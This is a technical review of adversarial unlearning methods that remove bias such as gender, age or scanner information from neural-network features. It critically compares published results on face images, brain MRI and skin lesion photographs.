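If every scan in a batch came from one scanner, the bias head could lower its loss just by raising a constant in its score for that scanner. The confusion update would then shift the embeddings needlessly, as it does when the bias classes are unequal. Dinsdale and colleagues put at least one scan from every dataset into each batch of 32 and found this made training more stable. Their smallest dataset supplied 452 of the 6,773 training scans, so about one in nine random batches would have contained none of its scans. They repeated scans from the smaller datasets to fill the batches.

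Cutting all three datasets to 452 scans each, to equalise the classes, removed no more scanner information than training on all the scans. It also raised the average error in predicted age on UK Biobank from 3.4 to 4.1 years.

Mixed batches are impossible when hospitals can't pool their scans. Souza and colleagues send one model from hospital to hospital, so each batch holds at most five scans, all from one hospital. They dropped the repeated sampling and still reduced accuracy in identifying 23 scanner types from 54% to 30%, while accuracy in classifying Parkinson's disease rose from 72% to 76%. The scanner types weren't equally common, so the chance level of about 4% for 23 equal classes doesn't apply. After unlearning, the head assigned most scans to two common types, which supplied 37.5% of the test set. A head with little information beyond the class frequencies would behave this way,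 but the 30% doesn't show how much scanner information remained.

In *FedHarmony* (Dinsdale, Jenkinson and Namburete, 2022), hospitals train copies of a model in parallel. Each hospital shares only the mean and standard deviation of every feature. To train its bias head, a hospital combines the features of its own scans with artificial features drawn from normal distributions with the other hospitals' means and standard deviations. This gives the head examples of every class without any scan leaving its hospital. The method assumes that the features are roughly normal and ignores any correlations between them.

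The three losses can also use different images, as in the face experiments. In the brain-scan version, a scan with no age label can still contribute to the bias classification and confusion losses, because the scanner is known for every scan. The engineer can also restrict these two losses to a balanced subset when the scanner and the task label are correlated. The drawback of separate datasets is that the confusion loss affects only the images it is computed on. Pose may therefore still be detectable in the features of the actors' photographs, even if it has been removed from those of the face dataset with pose labels.

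### Continuous biases

A bias head that outputs class probabilities can't directly handle a continuous property such as age. Alvi and colleagues treated their age bins as classes, but an ordinary classification label ignores the order of the bins. For a 66-year-old, a prediction of 65 is treated as just as wrong as a prediction of 20, although 65 gives much more information about the person's age.

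Dinsdale and colleagues used single-year bins and replaced the single correct answer with a *soft label*, a normal distribution centred on the true age with a standard deviation of 10 years. For a 66-year-old, the label assigns a probability of about 4% to age 66, almost as much to 65, and about one in a million to 20. The bias head is trained to minimise the KL divergence between this label and its output. The confusion loss is unchanged and still pushes the output towards equal probability for every year. They chose the standard deviation that gave the lowest age error on the test set after ordinary training, so the age errors before unlearning may be slightly too low.

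In a network that predicts sex from brain scans, removing age lowered accuracy only from 96.3% to 95.9%. The bias head's average error in predicting age rose from 3.3 to 17.5 years on UK Biobank and from 4.1 to 22.9 years on OASIS. These errors show that the head had come to give all ages almost the same probability, but they don't measure how much age information was left, because tiny differences between the probabilities then determine the predicted age. A probe for age would be a better test.

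### Signs of unstable training

When the alternation works, the bias head's loss rises and then levels off. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports this pattern with adversarial training. Without it, the loss fell sharply because the head could easily predict the unwanted attributes from the features. If the $K$ classes are balanced, the loss should settle near $\log K$.

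When each turn is longer, the head's accuracy rises and falls in a sawtooth pattern instead. In *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models*, a report originally written in 2020, Iftimie and Zinn (2025) tried to remove dialect information from a language model that detects hateful tweets. They alternated between training the dialect head on a frozen backbone and training the backbone to bring the head's output to 0.5. The head recovers some accuracy each time it trains, and the amount it recovers matters more than the drop that follows when the backbone changes.

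Accuracy well below chance can mean that the features still reveal the bias. Most of Iftimie and Zinn's dialect heads ended below 35% accuracy on a two-way choice. Such a head may be swapping the two dialects, or it may be predicting the rarer dialect for nearly everyone in an unbalanced test set. Only the first would show that the features still reveal dialect. Dinsdale and colleagues found a clearer case when they tried gradient reversal on two sets of brain scans. The head's accuracy fell to 7.2%, so swapping its predictions would have identified the dataset about 93% of the time. They found the confusion loss much more stable in the same network.

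The confusion loss can fail when the bias and the task are closely related. Dinsdale and colleagues made 80% of the younger people in their training data female and 80% of the older people male, then tried to remove information about sex from a network that predicts age. Within about five epochs, the training and validation losses exploded. They avoided this by using only a balanced subset of the data to remove the sex information.

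Another response is to change the weight on the confusion loss, but setting it too low leaves the bias in place. *Adversarial Debiasing for Unbiased Parameter Recovery* (2025) found this with a related method, where the model simply minimised its prediction error. Published values vary too widely to be a good guide. Alvi and colleagues gave the confusion loss a tenth of the weight of the main loss, Iftimie and Zinn gave it 19 times the weight, and *FedHarmony* gives it 100 times.

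These numbers aren't directly comparable, because the weight has a different effect in each scheme. In the 2018 algorithm, $\alpha$ sets the balance between two gradients within one update. If the confusion loss has its own update and its own Adam optimiser, multiplying the loss by 100 barely changes the step, because Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradients. The learning rate and the number of confusion updates then matter more.

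The hospitals' copies of the model can also drift apart when they train in parallel. When Dinsdale and colleagues added unlearning to ordinary federated training in 2022, the average age error rose from 3.7 to 8.2 years and a new classifier could identify the scanner 95% of the time, up from 64%. To address this, they penalized copies for moving far from the shared model and gave every hospital equal weight when combining the copies. With both changes, the error was 3.4 years and scanner-classification accuracy was 29%, where chance is 25%. Equal weighting without the penalty still reduced the figures to 3.8 years and 34%, although they describe the penalty as vital.

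### Unlearning at several stages, only when needed

A fixed schedule keeps applying the confusion loss even when the bias head's accuracy is already close to chance. In *Adaptive multi-stage domain unlearning for white-matter lesion segmentation*, Preložnik and Špiclin (2026) apply the loss only once a head has been recognising the scanner for some time. Their task is to outline damaged areas of the brain's white matter, such as those caused by multiple sclerosis. They added a bias head to each of the six encoder stages of nnU-Net, a widely used form of U-Net, and developed the method on 40 scans from two scanners.

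After a warm-up without unlearning, the program checks at every iteration whether each head's accuracy is above a threshold, set at chance plus a tolerance. The best tolerance was 0.25, which gives a threshold of 75% for two scanners. Once a head has stayed above the threshold for more than 20 iterations in a row, its confusion loss updates the encoder stage that the head reads and all earlier stages. The program recomputes the features before each of these updates because the previous update changed them. Every batch has equal numbers of scans from the two scanners. Removing the 20-iteration wait gave the worst segmentation, which Preložnik and Špiclin attribute to suppressing features before the network had learned the main task.

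Unlearning worked best at the three deepest stages, where the heads' accuracy fell from 99% to 67%, 48% and 50%. The heads at the first three stages still identified the scanner 100% of the time. Skip connections carry those early features to the decoder, so the network as a whole was far from invariant to the scanner. Unlearning at all six stages was less effective. It left the first head at 99% accuracy and brought only the bottleneck head close to chance.

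The network nevertheless performed better on new scanners. On three collections from outside the training data, its Dice scores were 0.64, 0.57 and 0.67, compared with 0.59, 0.52 and 0.61 for the standard nnU-Net. It found more of the real lesions but also marked more false ones. In the first collection, the share of detections that matched no reference lesion rose from 28% to 38%.

The adaptive schedule's contribution is less clear. In the tuning experiments, a single head at the bottleneck reached a Dice score of 0.719 with one confusion update per main update. The adaptive version with three heads reached 0.715, but Preložnik and Špiclin chose it because its average rank across five measures was slightly better.

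Preložnik and Špiclin's version also outperformed their implementation of the 2021 method, but that implementation had only one head, at the bottleneck, which was the worst of the three positions in the 2021 comparison. *Self-Supervised Multi-Stage Domain Unlearning for White-Matter Lesion Segmentation*, an earlier account of their work, reports that unlearning from the segmentation output made training unstable and the results worse, although Dinsdale and colleagues had found the end of the network to be the best position. The best position may depend on the task, since Dinsdale and colleagues segmented ordinary brain tissue in two-dimensional slices, whereas Preložnik and Špiclin segmented small lesions in three-dimensional scans.

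## Removing one known bias: results on faces and brain scans

Alvi and colleagues tested the confusion loss in two experiments with photographs of film actors. They removed gender information from a network that estimates age, and age information from a network that recognises gender.

### Estimating age without gender

Many of the actors' labels were wrong, because a picture on an IMDb profile often shows a co-star. To find the errors, Alvi and colleagues ran Microsoft's face analysis software on 150,000 pictures. They dropped any picture where the software's estimate of gender differed from the label, or its estimate of age differed by more than ten years. A gender classifier was right 75% of the time before the cleaning and 99% afterwards. Some of that rise may come from easier pictures rather than better labels, because the cleaning also removed correctly labelled faces that the software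 got wrong.

They trained a baseline network to predict only age and a second network with a gender head and the confusion loss. On the gender-balanced test set, a network that did not use gender should predict a similar distribution of ages for men and women. The KL divergence between the two distributions was 0.049 for the baseline and 0.027 for the second network. Accuracy in predicting age fell from 78.9% to 78.1%.

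The divergence fell by nearly half, but the confusion loss probably closed only about a quarter of the gap between men's and women's mean predicted ages. If two normal distributions have the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and means a distance $d$ apart, the divergence between them is $d^2/2\sigma^2$. A divergence of 0.049 then corresponds to a gap of $0.31\sigma$, and 0.027 to a gap of $0.23\sigma$. These figures are only approximate because the predicted ages aren't exactly normal.

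Accuracy is a coarse measure here, because Alvi and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if it fell in the right age bin or a neighbouring one. A network could place every woman one bin too low and every man one bin too high and still score 100%. Accuracy fell from 78.4% to 77.4% for women and from 79.4% to 78.9% for men, so the small gap between them widened slightly. Without figures from repeated runs, it's unclear how much any of these changes is due to chance.

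Alvi and colleagues also present t-SNE maps, which plot each embedding as a point in two dimensions and try to keep close neighbours close. Men and women occupy separate regions on the baseline's map and mix on the second network's map. This mixing is weak evidence that the second network's embeddings no longer contain gender information, because a classifier can read gender from a direction that contributes little to the distances between embeddings, and t-SNE may not show such a direction. The baseline's map also does not show that the network learned gender from the skewed ages, since its face recognition backbone probably separated men from women before that training.

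### Recognising gender when age gives it away

For the second experiment, Alvi and colleagues built two extremely skewed training sets. One contained only women up to 30 and men over 40, and the other only men up to 30 and women over 40. (The caption to their histograms gives the cut-offs as 35 and 45.) They then tested the networks on the balanced set. Networks trained in the ordinary way tended to repeat the pattern in their training data. For example, the network trained on young women and older men often mistook older women for men.

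Kim and colleagues ran a similar experiment to compare the confusion loss with their own method. They tested each network on an ordinary mix of actors and on the opposite training set, in which every person contradicts the pattern the network learned. The table gives accuracy in recognising gender.

| Experiment | Training photographs | Test photographs | Ordinary training | With confusion loss |
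|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alvi and colleagues | Young women, older men | Balanced | 70% | 86% |
| Alvi and colleagues | Older women, young men | Balanced | 62% | 82% |
| Kim and colleagues | Young women, older men | Ordinary mix | 84.4% | 85.6% |
| Kim and colleagues | Young women, older men | Opposite set | 59.9% | 63.7% |
| Kim and colleagues | Older women, young men | Ordinary mix | 69.8% | 69.9% |
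| Kim and colleagues | Older women, young men | Opposite set | 57.8% | 57.3% |

The gains of 16 and 20 points are the strongest results in the 2018 article. Gender classifiers reached 99% when trained on the cleaned pictures without the artificial skew, so the confusion loss recovered roughly half of the accuracy lost to the skew.

It is less clear how the network achieved this. In the first training set, everyone young is a woman and everyone older is a man, so features that contained no information about age could not contain any about gender either. The age head may also have trained on other photographs, which the method allows, but Alvi and colleagues don't specify which they used. If those photographs included older women and young men, the second network was trained on kinds of people who were missing from the baseline's training data.

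Kim and colleagues found much smaller gains, and their choice of test photographs explains only part of the difference. Judging by the sizes of their training sets, about 68% of the ordinary mix is young women and older men, so a network that learned this pattern would do fairly well on the mix. If people who contradict the pattern are equally hard to classify in both of Kim and colleagues' tests, the confusion loss would have gained about two points on a balanced test after training on the first set and about half a point after training on the second.

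Kim and colleagues also used a different network, a ResNet-18 pretrained on everyday objects, whereas Alvi and colleagues started with a face-recognition network and froze most of it. Researchers may also tune a competing method less carefully than their own. Whatever the reason, a second implementation did not reproduce the large gains of 2018.

The confusion loss did better when Kim and colleagues swapped the tasks and removed gender from networks that predict age. On the opposite sets, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 66.8% and from 48.9% to 64.2%, slightly more than with their own method. On the ordinary mix, accuracy fell from 77.2% to 75.1% after training on young women and older men. Some loss is expected there, because removing gender takes away a cue that was right for about two thirds of the test photographs.

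### Brain age on three scanners

Dinsdale and colleagues applied the method to a practical problem in brain imaging. Researchers often pool scans from several studies, but scanners differ in magnetic field strength, settings and manufacturer, and a network can learn those differences along with the anatomy. Dinsdale and colleagues trained a network to predict age from scans in three collections: UK Biobank, OASIS and Whitehall. The ages in the three collections overlapped heavily, so the scanner was a poor guide to age. (They also tested collections whose ages overlapped little, where removal is harder.)

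Their version of the method adds a confusion loss and also changes the main loss. Ordinary training averages the error over all scans, and UK Biobank supplied 81% of them. The new main loss averages the error within each collection first, so that all three count equally. Dinsdale and colleagues also trained a control network with equal weights and no confusion loss, to separate the effects of the two changes. The table gives the average error in years and a classifier's accuracy at identifying the scanner, where they give chance as 33%.

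| Training | UK Biobank | OASIS | Whitehall | Scanner accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.24 | 4.19 | 2.89 | 96% |
| Equal weights | 3.55 | 3.90 | 2.62 | 98% |
| Equal weights and confusion loss | 3.38 | 3.90 | 2.56 | 34% |

The full method did better than ordinary training on the two small collections and slightly worse on UK Biobank. In the control, equal weighting alone produced all of the improvement on OASIS and most of it on Whitehall. Averaged over the three collections, the error fell from 3.44 to 3.36 years with equal weighting and to 3.28 when the confusion loss was added, so each change contributed about half of the gain.

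Some of these differences are too small to interpret. The Whitehall test set had only 51 scans, and the errors on individual scans had a standard deviation of about 2.5 years, so the standard error of the average is about 0.35 years. That is far larger than the 0.06-year improvement from the confusion loss on that set. The 0.17-year improvement on UK Biobank is more credible because it comes from 1,377 scans, with a standard error of about 0.07 years. The main result is that the network lost most of the scanner information its bias head could use without becoming noticeably worse at predicting age.

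The 34% needs care because Dinsdale and colleagues measured it slightly differently from the 96%. They froze the embeddings in both cases, but for ordinary training they trained a new classifier on them, while for the full method they continued training the bias head that the backbone had just been trained to confuse. A new classifier might detect traces of the bias that this head had stopped using, so later work prefers to train new classifiers. *Scanner-agnostic MRI harmonization via SSIM-guided disentanglement* (2026), for instance, trains a separate scanner classifier for each version of the images it compares.

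The same work scores its classifiers by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for each class. This matters when the classes differ in size. UK Biobank supplied 84% of the test scans in the brain-age experiment, so a classifier could be right 84% of the time by always answering UK Biobank. The chance level is 33% only if accuracy is averaged over the three scanners or the test set has equal numbers of scans from each, and Dinsdale and colleagues don't specify either.

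In t-SNE maps by Dinsdale and colleagues, scans from different scanners form separate clusters before bias removal and mix together afterwards. The researchers take the first map as evidence that scanner effects influenced the age predictions, but it shows only that the embeddings differed between collections. Those differences could also have come from the participants or from image processing, since the UK Biobank scans had been processed with that project's own software.

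A second task was to outline brain tissue. When the network had labels for both collections, removing the bias made little difference. Even with the bias head in its best position, the Dice score was at most 0.004 higher than with ordinary training. But when few or none of the OASIS scans had labels, the confusion loss made the outlines of OASIS brains considerably better and more consistent.

### New scanners and 16 sites

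A hospital will often want to use a network on a scanner that supplied none of the training data. To simulate this, Dinsdale and colleagues trained on two collections and tested on the third. The table gives the average error, in years, on the collection left out.

| Collection left out | Ordinary training | Equal weights | Equal weights and confusion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank | 5.71 | 4.56 | 3.38 |
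| OASIS | 4.45 | 4.19 | 4.07 |
| Whitehall | 4.71 | 4.56 | 4.60 |

They conclude that removing scanner information produces features that work better on new scanners, but only the UK Biobank results strongly support this. On OASIS, the confusion loss improved on equal weighting by 0.12 years, and on Whitehall it was slightly worse. Both differences are well within the standard error.

Dinsdale and colleagues describe a significant improvement on UK Biobank as an unseen dataset, but the two networks they cite had trained on UK Biobank and Whitehall, so the unseen dataset was OASIS. The large improvement belongs to a different pair of networks, trained on OASIS and Whitehall. In that pair, the network with the confusion loss had an error on UK Biobank of 3.38 years, with a standard deviation of 2.64. Both numbers are identical to those of the network trained on all three datasets, including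 5,508 UK Biobank scans. This could be a coincidence, but it would be surprising if training on those scans had made no difference, and the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

Dinsdale and colleagues also tried the method on ABIDE, a collection of scans from autism studies at 16 sites, each of which supplied between 27 and 165 training scans. Accuracy at predicting the site fell from 55.9% to 6.42%, where chance is 6.25%. The error in predicted age fell at every site except one, where participants were much older than at the others. The method can therefore run with many small datasets. The improvements at individual sites are uncertain, however, because the test set has only roughly three to 18 scans per site and Dinsdale and colleagues report no control with equal weights.

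The bias head's starting accuracy of 55.9% may be too low for its later failure to be good evidence that the bias was removed. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (Rahbar, 2026) tested how well a simple classifier can identify the site of an ABIDE scan, using a scale on which zero is chance and one is perfect. On scans from six sites, the classifier scored about 0.95, even when it was given only the raw image shrunk to 12 by 12 by 12 points. The bias head's 55.9% would be about 0.53 on this scale, though the comparison is rough because Rahbar used fewer sites and prepared the scans differently.

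### Later tests of scanner removal

Independent tests of Dinsdale and colleagues' method have found real but uneven benefits. In *A domain adaptation benchmark for T1-weighted brain magnetic resonance image segmentation*, Saat, Nogovitsyn and colleagues (2022) used scans of 180 people, 60 scanned on each of three manufacturers' machines. They adapted networks from one manufacturer's scans to another's, in six combinations. The networks had to separate the brain from the skull and outline three types of tissue. All but one of the methods compared could use some labelled scans from the new manufacturer, and the remaining method needed only unlabelled scans.

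The confusion loss had the best Dice score in one of six combinations on each task, while retraining the network's first two layers had the best score in three. The confusion loss did better on the Hausdorff distance, which measures how far the predicted boundary is from the reference. It came first on this measure in three combinations for the skull task and five for the tissue task. It may be particularly good at preventing stray patches far from the correct region, which barely affect the Dice score but greatly increase the Hausdorff distance.

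Dinsdale and colleagues had found that their results hardly depended on the loss weights. But when Saat and colleagues used the published weights, training either failed to converge or gave poor results, so they had to search for new weights.

The Parkinson's study by Souza and colleagues is more encouraging, because removing scanner information from the network's features made its diagnoses more accurate. More than half of the study's 83 centres supplied scans only of healthy people, so a scan's origin often indicates the diagnosis. If the test scans came from the same mix of centres, using this shortcut would have raised the network's original score. The improvement after discouraging the shortcut therefore suggests that the network had learned more about the disease.

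These datasets can't show exactly how much a network relies on the bias, because real scans contain many unlabelled differences. To avoid this problem, Stanley, Souza and colleagues (2023), in *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence*, made 2,002 artificial brain scans. They started with an average brain and changed its shape slightly to represent individual variation. A local change in one region represented a disease, and a change in another represented a bias. The bias appeared in 70% of the diseased brains and 30% of the healthy ones.

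An ordinary network used the bias as a shortcut. When the two regions were next to each other, it detected the disease 22.1 percentage points more often in brains with the bias than in brains without it. (The figures here are relative to a network trained on the same brains without the bias.) The confusion loss brought the bias head's accuracy down to chance but reduced the gap only to 12.2 points. When the regions were in opposite halves of the brain, the loss reduced the gap from 17.4 to 4.6 points. Changing how much each training example counts, a much simpler remedy, almost eliminated both gaps.

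The bias head in this experiment missed information about the bias that was still in the features. Suppose the network predicts disease correctly 85% of the time, close to the accuracy Stanley and colleagues report. Someone could guess that a brain has the bias whenever the network predicts disease, and that it doesn't otherwise. Even if the network made no use of the bias, this guess would be right about $0.85\times0.7+0.15\times0.3=64\%$ of the time. The disease predictions are computed from the features, so the features must allow the bias to be predicted with at least 64% accuracy, but the head did no better than 50%.

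### Does scanner information cause the failures?

Brain scans contain scanner information in many forms, so simple processing does not remove it. *Image-encoded biological and non-biological variables may be used as shortcuts* (2023) found that a network could identify a scan's site even after the researchers removed all brightness information and kept mostly the shape of the brain. Rahbar found that networks with random weights preserve site information as well as networks trained on tens of thousands of scans, and adjusting for age, sex and diagnosis barely changed the result. A network's features can therefore contain scanner information even if the network has learned nothing about scanners.

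Current work often uses *foundation models*, large networks that other researchers have trained on big datasets and that users apply without changing the weights. Rahbar used two statistical methods to remove site information from the frozen features of such a model. The site score fell from 0.94 to 0.07 with one and to zero with the other, but neither significantly improved predictions of sex or autism at new sites. Removing site information from every stage of a network that outlines brain structures cut its Dice score at new sites from 0.84 to 0.18. Removing the same number of random directions left the score at 0.83, so the directions that carried site information evidently carried anatomical information too.

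Luu and Tuchinov (2026), in *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure*, challenge the assumption that networks fail on new data because of scanner information. They took frozen features from eight sources, including four foundation models, for MRI scans from 17 public datasets. A simple classifier used these features to recognise the type of scan, such as T1 or T2, with a balanced accuracy of 84% to 97% within a dataset, but only 44% to 72% on a dataset left out of training. Each of the eight sets of features also revealed which dataset a scan came from, with a balanced accuracy of 84% to 95% (chance is 6%).

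Features from the model 3DINO were the best for both identifying the dataset a scan came from and recognising scan types in a new dataset. If dataset information had caused the failures, these features should have transferred worst. Luu and Tuchinov then applied four removal methods to each set of features. None of the 32 combinations significantly improved recognition on new datasets, and seven made it significantly worse.

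They trace the failures to how the features encode scan type. The difference between T1 and T2 scans may lie along one direction in embedding space in one dataset and along a different direction in another. A classifier that has learned the first direction then fails on the second dataset, whether or not the dataset can be identified from the features. Removing dataset information also removes some of these differences in encoding, because they help distinguish the datasets.

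These results do not directly contradict those of Dinsdale and colleagues. One of the four methods was adversarial, but it used gradient reversal instead of a confusion loss, and it left dataset accuracy at 72% or more. All four also operated on features from a frozen backbone. Training the backbone with a confusion loss could lead it to encode the scan type the same way everywhere, but the loss directly rewards only features that keep the bias head from identifying the scanner.

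## Several bias heads on one backbone

A network that estimates age can pick up pose and ancestry from a face as well as gender, so an engineer may want to remove all three. When Alvi and colleagues attach $M$ bias heads to one embedding, the bias classification loss and the confusion loss become

$$L_{\text{bias}}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\beta_m L_{\text{bias},m},\qquad L_{\text{conf}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}L_{\text{conf},m}.$$

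The backbone still minimises $L_{\text{main}}+\alpha L_{\text{conf}}$, with $\alpha=0.1$. Each head $m$ has a weight $\beta_m$, which Alvi and colleagues set to one.

The weights $\beta_m$ have little influence on what the backbone removes. The classification loss of head $m$ changes only head $m$, so $\beta_m$ works like a learning rate for that head and makes no difference if the head trains to convergence. Removing one bias more strongly than the others would require a separate weight on each confusion loss. The averaging also weakens each head's influence on the backbone. With three heads, each confusion loss is multiplied by about 0.033, compared with 0.1 for a single head.

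### Labels from separate datasets

Each head computes its two losses only on images labeled for its attribute, so no image needs labels for age, gender, pose and ancestry together.

To train the ancestry head, Alvi and colleagues built their own dataset, Labeled Ancestral Origin Faces in the Wild. They searched Bing for images using 43 origin terms, such as "German" or "Polish", combined with "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl", and found 20,000 photographs of faces. They removed duplicates and sorted the remaining 14,000 by hand into the four broad groups. The dataset has about as many men as women, and more than a third of the faces are turned away from the camera. This variety matters because a head trained on skewed pictures could learn gender or pose instead of ancestry. The accuracy of the labels depends on the search results and the researchers' visual judgement, since nobody asked the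 people in the pictures about their ancestry.

### Four face tasks with three biases removed from each

Alvi and colleagues used each of age, ancestry, gender and pose in turn as the main task and removed the other three from the features. The table shows how accurately a classifier predicted each bias from features learned with ordinary training and with three bias heads.

| Main task | Bias | Ordinary training | Three bias heads | Chance | Unlearned |
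|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Ancestry | 83% | 25% | 25% | 100% |
| Age | Gender | 99% | 56% | 50% | 88% |
| Age | Pose | 66% | 24% | 20% | 91% |
| Ancestry | Age | 58% | 12% | 8% | 92% |
| Ancestry | Gender | 99% | 51% | 50% | 98% |
| Ancestry | Pose | 56% | 25% | 20% | 86% |
| Gender | Age | 70% | 12% | 8% | 94% |
| Gender | Ancestry | 85% | 26% | 25% | 98% |
| Gender | Pose | 62% | 22% | 20% | 95% |
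| Pose | Age | 68% | 12% | 8% | 93% |
| Pose | Ancestry | 88% | 39% | 25% | 78% |
| Pose | Gender | 99% | 57% | 50% | 86% |

The last column is the share of the accuracy above chance that disappeared. For gender in the age network, accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.56, and chance is 0.50, so the share is

$$\frac{0.99-0.56}{0.99-0.50}=\frac{0.43}{0.49}\approx 88\%.$$

For nine of the twelve biases, the classifier's accuracy ended within five percentage points of chance. Ancestry was hardest to remove from the pose network, where the classifier still identified it 39% of the time. Alvi and colleagues don't explain why, but they suggest giving the heads different weights or adjusting the weights automatically during training.

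The figures for age as a bias are hard to interpret. The network trained specifically to estimate age was right 79% of the time, counting neighbouring age bins as correct. Features trained for gender would be unlikely to give the exact bin 70% of the time, so neighbouring bins probably count here too. But then random guessing would be right more than 20% of the time, not 8%, and the percentages unlearned would be wrong.

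Removing three biases didn't reduce accuracy on most of the main tasks. Accuracy rose from 94% to 95% for ancestry and stayed at 99% for gender and 84% for pose, but fell from 79% to 74% for age. Alvi and colleagues point to the strong gender bias in the age data, but that can't be the whole explanation, because removing gender alone had lowered age accuracy by less than one percentage point. Most of the loss must come from removing pose and ancestry, or from training three heads together.

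### Two biases in a face recogniser

Removing a second bias can make the first harder to detect. *PASS* (Dhar, Gleason and colleagues, 2021) applies the confusion loss to networks that decide whether two photographs show the same person. This is difficult because a person's identity normally determines their gender and skin tone, so features that identify people perfectly would also reveal both. *PASS* leaves the recognition network unchanged and trains one small layer to convert the network's 512 features into 256. It gives each bias its own weight on the confusion loss and uses several classifiers per bias instead of one head.

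They then trained probes to identify gender from the features of the network ArcFace. The probes were correct 82.1% of the time on the original features, 73.7% after they removed gender, and 68.4% after they removed gender and skin tone together. The last two versions used different training photographs, which may explain part of the difference. The comparison is fairer for a second recognition network, Crystalface, because they used the same photographs to remove skin tone alone and to remove both biases. A probe's accuracy on skin tone was 83.8% when they removed skin tone alone and 79.4% when they removed gender as well.

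Removing the biases reduced recognition accuracy modestly. With ArcFace, at a threshold that wrongly accepts one in 10,000 pairs of different people, the original features matched 95.3% of same-person pairs. This fell to 93.4% after removing skin tone, and was the same after removing both biases.

Removing both biases improved fairness less consistently than the probes' results might suggest. At the strictest threshold, it cut the difference between men's and women's match rates from 2.1 to 0.3 percentage points. At the middle threshold the difference stayed at 1.5 points, and at the loosest it grew from 1.3 to 1.7.

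### Seven heads on skin lesions

The least encouraging result with several heads comes from skin cancer diagnosis. In *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020) examined seven artefacts in photographs of skin lesions: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink markings and patches stuck to the skin. They hand-labelled all seven in 2,594 training images from the public International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) archive, and most of the artefacts in 872 test images from a teaching atlas.

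No single artefact was strongly correlated with malignancy, so Bissoto and colleagues built "trap sets", in which they strengthened the correlations in the training images and reversed them in the test images. A network that relies on artefacts does badly on these test images. They attached seven bias heads, one per artefact, and trained the backbone with gradient reversal instead of a confusion loss.

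They measured performance by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen malignant lesion a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On the trap test, the seven heads raised the AUC of a ResNet-18 network from 0.447, slightly worse than chance, to 0.514, about chance. Replacing everything outside the lesion with the average training image gave a higher AUC, 0.624. The heads were more useful on the atlas, where AUC rose from 0.722 to 0.760 on images taken through a dermatoscope (a skin microscope) and from 0.658 to 0.682 on ordinary photographs.

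Bissoto and colleagues concluded that current methods were "not ready" for skin lesions. They had also tried about 25,000 training images, deeper bias heads and a different position for the heads, without improvement.

Bissoto and colleagues' design may have made the biases harder to remove. The bias heads were single layers that read the features halfway through the network, while the main head contained the entire second half. The main head could therefore extract artefacts from those features that a single layer couldn't detect. However, moving the heads later in a larger network didn't help, so their position can't be the only problem. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei also object that Bissoto and colleagues never tested the heads separately, so one or two harmful heads might have spoiled the results of the other five.

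### Surgical markings and rulers, one head at a time

Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei therefore tested single heads before combining them. To create a bias towards surgical markings, they deleted the benign lesions with markings from the ISIC training images and added 20 altered copies of each malignant one. They did the same for rulers, using 18 copies of each malignant lesion. The test set had one plain and one marked picture of each of 130 lesions, 23 of them malignant. For the ruler test, they added rulers digitally to the plain pictures.

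The table gives the average AUC from six training runs. "Learning Not to Learn" is Kim and colleagues' method, which uses gradient reversal and an entropy term. The hybrid combines the confusion loss with gradient reversal.

| Training | Markings: plain | Markings: marked | Rulers: plain | Rulers: with ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.990 | 0.902 | 0.999 | 0.831 |
| Learning Not to Learn | 0.991 | 0.957 | 0.997 | 0.874 |
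| Confusion loss | 0.998 | 0.917 | 0.992 | 0.938 |
| Hybrid | 0.998 | 0.949 | 0.999 | 0.958 |

With ordinary training, adding a ruler lowered the AUC by 0.168. The confusion loss reduced this drop to 0.054 and the hybrid to 0.041. The hybrid's advantage over the confusion loss is about the size of the variation between runs, but both did much better than ordinary training.

The confusion loss was less effective on surgical markings. It raised the AUC on marked images by only 0.015, and accuracy at the usual threshold of 0.5 fell from 85.3% to 83.6%. The best method therefore differed between the two artefacts, even with the same network and test lesions.

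### Camera type on five architectures

Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei then used the original training images, without the artificial skew, to make a network that works with unfamiliar cameras. ISIC does not record which instrument took each image, so they used the image's dimensions as a stand-in and trained a head to recognise the eight most common sizes. They tested the networks on five sets of images, two taken through a dermatoscope and three with ordinary cameras. The table shows the AUC for each network architecture, averaged over the five sets.

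| Architecture | Ordinary | Learning Not to Learn | Confusion loss | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B3 | 0.672 | 0.660 | 0.778 | 0.740 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.762 | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.748 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 0.760 | 0.744 | 0.805 | 0.769 |
| DenseNet | 0.707 | 0.721 | 0.765 | 0.769 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.670 | 0.692 | 0.729 | 0.717 |

The confusion loss helped four of the five architectures and harmed ResNet-101, which did worse on all five test sets. The largest gains were mostly in architectures that had generalised poorly with ordinary training. EfficientNet-B3, for example, had a below-chance AUC of 0.477 on a set of Korean patients with ordinary training, and the confusion loss raised it to 0.685.

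Individual results are much less certain than these averages. Two of the test sets have only 100 images each, 20 of them malignant, so an AUC of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.06. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei also don't report how much the results of this experiment vary between training runs.

### Pairs of heads

They next combined the camera head with a second head for either markings or rulers, using ResNeXt-101. A single camera head with the confusion loss averaged 0.805 over the five test sets, better than all 14 pairs, the best of which averaged 0.786. The worst pair, which used Learning Not to Learn for the camera and the hybrid for markings, averaged 0.625, far below ordinary training at 0.760.

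The paper's summary table of the best configurations makes the combinations look better than they are. It is captioned as ResNeXt-101, but its row for ordinary training contains the EfficientNet-B3 results, which average only 0.672. Half of the pairs did worse than the correct figure for ordinary training.

Adding a second head lowered the average in all four pairs that included the best camera head. In the ten pairs with a weaker camera head, it raised the average in five and lowered it in five. When the researchers used the hybrid for both camera and markings, the average rose from 0.769 to 0.786.

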